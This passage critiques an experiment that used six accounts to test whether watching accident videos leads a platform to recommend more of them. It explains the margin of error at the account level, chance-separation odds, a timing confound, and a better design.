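The margin of error is the easiest fault to correct. If the analysis treats each account, rather than each video, as one observation, the difference is still 15 points, but the margin grows from four points to about 16.5, so the true effect could be zero. No result from this design could have been conclusive without further assumptions. Six accounts can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of these one group has the three highest shares, so even a perfect separation between watchers and skippers would happen by chance one time in ten. With four accounts in each group, the chance falls to about one in 35. If accounts kept varying as much as these six did, having ten in each group would reduce the margin to about seven points.

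Using more accounts would not correct for running the two kinds of account at different hours. If people upload most footage of a pile-up in the morning, the watchers would have seen more accident videos whatever they did. The group should run both kinds of account at the same hours, on separate connections, over several weeks, and have someone label the videos without knowing which account received them. For now, the group can accurately report that on one day, three accounts that watched accident videos received more of them than three accounts that skipped everything.
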